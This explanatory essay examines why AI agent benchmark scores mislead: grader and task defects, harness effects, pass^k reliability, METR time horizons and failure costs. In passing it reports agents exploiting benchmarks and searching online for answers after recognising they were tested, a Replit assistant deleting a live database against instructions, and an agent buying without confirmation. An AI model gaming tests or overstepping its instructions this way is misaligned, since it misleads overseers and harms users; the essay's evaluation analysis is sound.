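Grading errors have lowered a strong model's score by a lot on some benchmarks. Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% on the hard version of CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming. After researchers corrected the grading by hand, the score was 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

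Other errors make scores too high. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks, including GAIA, for two basic faults. The first, found in seven benchmarks, is a task that an agent can pass without the intended skill, or can't pass even with it. The second, also found in seven, is a grader whose verdict doesn't match whether the agent completed the task.

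| Benchmark | What went wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | The tests used too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a model judge nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

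The best-known result is from τ-bench, where the customer in 38% of airline tasks asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should stay the same in these tasks, so an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. A good agent would also pass these tasks, by looking up the ticket and refusing the request, so τ-bench doesn't overstate every agent's ability by 38 points.

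In OSWorld, a test of computer use, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%. The estimated loss is also 28%, the most this fault could cause.

A benchmark can run its tools without the grader checking what they did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) tested 34 tools meant to change data, across four benchmarks, and found seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, the tool reports that it has changed a patient's record, but by design it writes nothing, and the grader accepts the report as proof. The benchmark's success rate therefore measures whether the agent sent the expected request, which is close to what a single-call test measures.

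The same audit found that the grader for τ²-Bench's phone-support tasks rewards adding data to a suspended line. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so it may have had little effect on published scores.

Designers can catch some of these errors before release. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) ran an agent on every scenario and examined why it failed. It accepted a scenario only when every remaining failure came from real difficulty, not from a fragile text pattern or a fixed order that the task didn't require.

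*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies a similar check to finished results. Its reviewers sorted 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures into genuine agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. The same method could separate harmless mismatches from real mistakes in GTA's results. But reviewing only failures can't catch wrong answers that passed, so it can only raise a score. A fair audit of GTA would also recheck a sample of the passes.

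### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

A low success rate can also come from a strict scoring rule that works as intended. In *Harness-Bench*, the average score over all runs was 64.3 out of 100, but only 25.6% of runs earned full credit. In one policy-review task, 64 of 70 model-harness combinations got the main rulings right, but 21 of them left an exception out of the written record.

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. In the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average score than Qwen3.8-27B (71.0 to 65.1), but Qwen earned full credit more often (33.2% to 27.0%). The full-credit gap is 17 tasks and could be partly luck.

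Strict scoring lowers scores most when a task has many checks. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, an overview of a newer computer-use benchmark, the benchmark's 108 tasks have about 27 checkpoints each on average, and the main score counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. If mistakes were independent, an agent that passed each checkpoint 97% of the time would complete about 44% of the tasks.

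### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Some faults let an agent score points it hasn't earned. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

That result shows what a deliberate attack could achieve, but agents may behave very differently in ordinary runs. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reviewed all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard and set the scores of eight to zero because they used exploits. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points and changed no model's rank. *OWE-Bench* keeps its grader and hidden answers away from the agent, so exploits could affect scores more on less protected benchmarks.

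Agents with web access can also look for a benchmark's answers online. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that this happened in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After processing about 30 million tokens, some agents worked out that they were being tested and then searched for the benchmark itself.

GTA's tasks and answers have been on the public web since July 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and an agent with a search tool might find them. Either would raise scores, so neither can explain a low one. A model that had memorized most of the answers should have scored far above GPT-5's 60.9%. A smaller leak could still make the tasks look easier than they are, particularly the search questions, where remembering one fact can replace several steps.

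### How precise is a score on 172 queries?

GPT-4's 46.59% on GTA is based on 172 queries. If we treat them as a random sample from a much larger pool, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.4659 and n = 172, the margin is about 7.5 percentage points, which gives a range from 39.1% to 54.0%. The formula assumes every answer is either right or wrong, so it is slightly inexact for GTA, which gives partial credit. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,060 queries.

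The real margin is probably wider, because GTA's annotators wrote many of the queries by expanding the same 15 samples. A model that can't handle one sample may fail most of the tasks based on it. If the queries were spread evenly over the 15 samples, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow to about 10.7 points.

Running each task more often doesn't fully solve this. *OWE-Bench* has 208 runs per model but only 26 tasks, and it calculates its intervals from the 26 task averages. Eight attempts at one task give a better estimate for that task, but they don't show how the model would do on other tasks.

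Sampling error can raise or lower a score, so it can't explain why nearly all the models in the 2024 GTA results scored low.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

Designers often remove tasks that current models can solve, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. This filtering lowers scores. If a designer writes 1,000 tasks, a model solves 800 of them and the designer keeps the other 200, that model's recorded score on the new test is zero. Another model with the same overall ability could score much higher if it tends to fail on different tasks, so filtering with one model also biases the comparison against that model.

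*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates tasks meant to be difficult and to cover more combinations of tools. Models that had scored near the maximum on τ²-Bench scored lower on the new tasks. This shows that a test can be harder than τ²-Bench, but the new scores don't estimate how often the models would fail ordinary customers.

Testing only on low-scoring tasks can also exaggerate an improvement. *TTHE* (2026), a method in which a program rewrites an agent's prompts and skills, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score on 30 office tasks from 48.9% to 69.4%. But the researchers chose those tasks from a pool of 112 because the original harness had scored below 60% on each. If scores on the other 82 had stayed the same, the average gain over the whole pool would have been about 5.5 points instead of 20.5. Some of the 30 tasks may also have had low scores by chance, and those scores would tend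 to rise on a second run even with the same harness.

Other low scores come from tasks that no agent could be expected to solve. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) includes wrong reference answers, unclear or contradictory instructions and broken environments among the categories of defects it checks for. GTA's question about a price "in January" is a mild case of unclear instructions, since it doesn't give the year.

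### What a human baseline adds

A human baseline helps show how much of a low score comes from bad questions or from a grader that rejects right answers. People scored 92% on GAIA, where answers had to match the reference almost exactly, so these defects can have lowered their score by at most eight points. The same defects are unlikely to explain most of the 77-point gap between people and GPT-4 with plugins in 2023, unless the grader rejected the model's right answers much more often because of how they were written.

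The main GTA results don't include a human score. The annotators solved each task with the real tools, which shows that each task can be solved, but they also wrote the reference answers. Testing people who hadn't seen those answers would give a better estimate of how often the grader rejects a good reply. For a fair comparison with the agents, they would need the same tools and time limits.

Yao and colleagues used an easier check, running a reference solution for each of *Harness-Bench*'s 300 tasks and confirming that it got full credit. This rules out impossible tasks, although the grader could still reject a different valid solution. The empty-reply agent illustrates why Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting simple baselines. On GTA's objective queries, an empty reply scores zero because it contains none of the required phrases.

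### Do harness failures matter to users?

Users deal with the whole system, so many harness failures are real failures. If someone asks how much they spent on food and gets only a plan to read the bill, the request has failed, even if a different harness would have prompted GPT-4 to continue. Someone choosing a product needs the score and cost of its model in the harness it uses. On *Harness-Bench*'s general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and earned full credit less often.

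But a benchmark's harness may not be the one that people use. GTA's original harness rejected replies with several tool calls at once, and a user whose software accepts such replies would not see those failures. A developer also needs to know whether the model or the harness caused a problem, because a harness is usually much easier to change than a model. SafeActBench's paired runs and *Harness-Bench* are more useful for finding the cause than a single score.

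Grader errors are different because they affect the score but not what the user receives. A person who reads "$1,797" has the right price even if the grader's phrase list rejects it. A doctor who is wrongly told that a patient's record has changed has been misled, even though the benchmark counts the task as a success.

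## What does a low success rate say about reliability?

Suppose an agent completes 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and both the harness and the grader are sound. A user still can't tell from that average whether the agent can do a particular task at all, or whether it will do the same task again tomorrow. Nor can the user tell whether a reworded request or a tool timeout would make the agent fail, or whether the agent would notice that it had failed.

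Engineers measure these properties separately. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses four dimensions for AI systems in general: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It adds recoverability and governability for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world.

### Two agents with the same average

If an agent attempts the same task k times independently, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do. Both are averaged over the benchmark's tasks, and both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises toward the share of tasks that the agent can ever solve, while pass^k falls toward the share that it always solves.

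Agent A, which always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, would have the same average success rate as agent B, which solves each task on 60% of attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 0.6⁸ = 1.7% |

Someone who has learned which tasks agent A solves can hand those over and stop checking, while agent B's work always needs checking. But agent B is the better choice when checking is easy and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer with good automatic tests can run it until the tests pass, which will nearly always happen within eight attempts. An agent that issues refunds can't work this way, because a wrong refund has already gone out by the time anyone checks it.

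Agent A's advantage also depends on the user being able to tell which tasks it can solve. If those tasks look just like the others, the user has to check agent A's work too.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that introduced pass^k, gives formulas for estimating both measures. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then for that task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

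pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so n must be at least k. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, six contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, and on average this shortcut overestimates pass^2 for a single task.

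Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power k usually underestimates pass^k, because it treats all tasks as equally hard. It would give agent A a pass^8 of 1.7% instead of 60%.

A single average is therefore compatible with a wide range of pass^8 scores. For GPT-4's 46.59% on GTA, the range is from about 0.2% to 46.59%. Pass^8 can't exceed the average, because an agent can't succeed on all eight attempts more often than it succeeds on one, so a low average proves that the agent can't reliably solve most of those tasks. A high average is weaker evidence about reliability, since an agent that averages 90% could still have a pass^8 as low as 43%.

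### τ-bench

τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change a database. A language model plays the customer and follows a script that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. The agent should return the bottle and mention both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

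The score for a conversation is:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still pass.

The customer's goal and the starting database stay the same in every attempt at a task, but the conversation varies. Pass^k therefore measures whether the agent can handle the same request when the customer phrases it differently.

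GPT-4o had the best average of the 12 models in the 2024 results. It succeeded on 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If all the retail tasks had been equally hard, a 61.2% average would have given a pass^8 of about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore between agents A and B, since it solved some tasks nearly every time and others only sometimes.

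The researchers read 40 failed retail conversations and traced four to faulty instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. It made a wrong decision under the policy in 25% and completed only part of the request in 19%.

They also tested GPT-4o without the policy document. Its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense rather than the shop's rules. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because the airline's rules are harder to guess. An agent that succeeds by guessing the rules may fail when a company changes them, even if it has passed every earlier test.

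Repeated success doesn't always show skill either. The agent that passed 38% of the airline tasks by returning empty replies would pass the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 would also be 38%.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the newest broad test with repeated attempts, reported in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 public questions and at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

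Their 12 metrics fall into four groups.

| Property | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task | Whether the outcome, actions and cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, changed data formats, made tools fail with 20% probability | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Whether its confidence matched its success |
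| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in the records | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious it was |

An overall score averages the first three properties. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but this score improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better, but they were hardly more consistent. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each attempt, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to solve a task.

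Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the request without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", caused more trouble for some of them. This suggests that a benchmark with one fixed wording per task can miss a common source of failure.

Part of the slow progress may come from how the researchers measured consistency. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, the task's outcome consistency is:

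(2p − 1)²

This consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.04. An agent with a 10% average must score at least 0.64 because it fails so regularly, while an agent with a 50% average can score 0. A model that improved from 10% to 50% on every task would therefore look less consistent, despite being more useful. An agent with a 95% average must score at least 0.81, so consistency has to improve as accuracy approaches 100%.

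Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it counts only repeated successes. Rabanser and colleagues also found a gap between pass@k and pass^k, which means the agents often failed at tasks they could sometimes solve. So the agents are inconsistent, but the trend in the overall score probably understates how much more useful the models have become.

Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the inconsistency. Leaving out the flawed airline tasks raised accuracy but didn't reliably raise consistency. It also made the agents' confidence match their scores more closely, since an agent that is right but marked wrong appears overconfident.

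The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so another harness could give different results. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero where they could. Products that use a more random setting may be less consistent than these results suggest.

### Does the agent know when it has failed?

An agent that fails 40% of the time is much easier to use if it flags doubtful answers. Calibration measures whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate on average, and discrimination measures whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.

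An agent can be well calibrated and still not help users find its errors. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its calibration is perfect, but the user can't tell which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues combine calibration and discrimination in one score:

predictability = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% would score 0.84 on this measure. A high predictability score doesn't prove that the agent's confidence helps the user choose which answers to check, so discrimination has to be reported separately.

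Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models doing particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models discriminated less well than older ones. So on open-ended research questions like GAIA's, newer models solve more tasks but don't give users a clearly better way to spot the remaining errors.

### The 50% in METR's time horizon

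METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of progress called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The November update added tasks that take people far longer. Despite this fast progress, an agent with a 12-hour horizon still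 fails about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and also reports horizons at 80% success. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon by more than four-fifths.

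The curve through those two points would reach 90% success at about 9 minutes, 95% at about 4 minutes and 99% at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. An agent would also have to complete about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time.

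The 99% estimate for GPT-5 is also rough because human time predicts difficulty better at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

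METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, the tasks that agents can do very reliably are much shorter than the 50% horizon, but their length may be growing just as fast.

In METR's data, GPT-5 averaged near 50% on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so this corresponds to a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. Six successes in six runs can still slightly overstate reliability, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed six times in a row 53% of the time.

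The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how the calculation handles uncertain human times. None of the changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

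### From benchmark scores to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of a particular project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when scoring was based on the overall quality of the work instead of automatic checks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

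These gains come only partly from better agents, because the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. They may also have given the agents harder work as their trust grew, which would hide some of the improvement.

The rates also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. The agents are therefore partly like agent A, since a researcher can learn which kinds of task to keep. But even on the training-run checks, they failed about one time in five.

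*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with company data. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is roughly 12 minutes, according to Naam's figures.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam estimated the horizons for these ratios from a general index of model capability, not from METR's direct measurements. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. A task that takes a researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day. Some real tasks may also be impossible, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

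A small test at Epoch AI, a research group, supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of them lead its index of model capability. Epoch's standard may be unusually strict, but the result shows that a top benchmark position doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

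Models' low success rates may be partly due to the judgment that real work requires. According to Newsroom America, METR's November tests included some tasks that required judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

All of this evidence concerns software and research. None of these studies compares an agent's score on a test like GTA with its results in a product that reads users' photos. To make that comparison, researchers would need to use the same model, harness and definition of success in both settings.

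### What a low score justifies

If an agent fails half of a benchmark's tasks, a company shouldn't let it do similar tasks unsupervised without better evidence. Its pass^k can't be higher than its average success rate, and real requests may be messier than the benchmark's. Better evidence could show that the agent works well enough with another harness, or that the grader rejected many good answers.

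A low score is much weaker evidence about routine tasks, especially when the designers chose tasks because models failed them. Suppose that 95% of a shop's requests are routine and an agent handles 98% of those correctly, but only 30% of the difficult ones. Its overall success rate is 94.6%, but a benchmark made only of difficult requests would correctly give it 30%.

The 30% success rate on difficult requests still matters to the shop if nobody can identify those requests in advance. The agent would give a wrong result to 70% of the customers who make them, and about 35% of its mistakes would come from routine requests because there are so many of them. To estimate how reliable the agent is on its own requests, the shop could run it several times on a sample of them and sort the results by request type.

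### What a failure costs

A success rate counts every failure the same. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit AI assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. On a benchmark, either could count the same as an answer in the wrong format.

The harm a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone notices it and can undo it. People notice a deleted database quickly, and a recent backup limits the damage. The extra chair in the wedding budget costs only $5, but the spreadsheet looks correct, so the hotel may never find the mistake. A chatbot run by New York City gave business owners illegal advice, and someone who follows such advice may not discover the problem until it has caused harm.

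Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety score:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits serious violations in 2%. Most users would much prefer the first agent, since a serious violation can easily do more than four times as much harm as a minor one. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the same pattern in agents generally, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

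On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A customer might notice an overcharge but has little reason to report a refund that is too large.

When a person checks the work, even a low success rate can save time. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, checking the agent's version takes 10 minutes, and the person redoes every failed task. The average time per task is:

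10 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

With a success rate of 60%, this comes to 34 minutes, a saving of 26. The agent saves time whenever its success rate is above about 17%, which is the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. This helps explain why coding assistants became popular while they still made many mistakes. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant that a person supervises, but not for an agent that works alone.

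The calculation assumes that the person catches every mistake and that a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up. In GTA's egg-box task, the wrong answer "one box" looks reasonable, and the person can find the error only by looking at the carton again and redoing the sum. Checking then takes about as long as doing the task, so the agent saves no time however often it succeeds.
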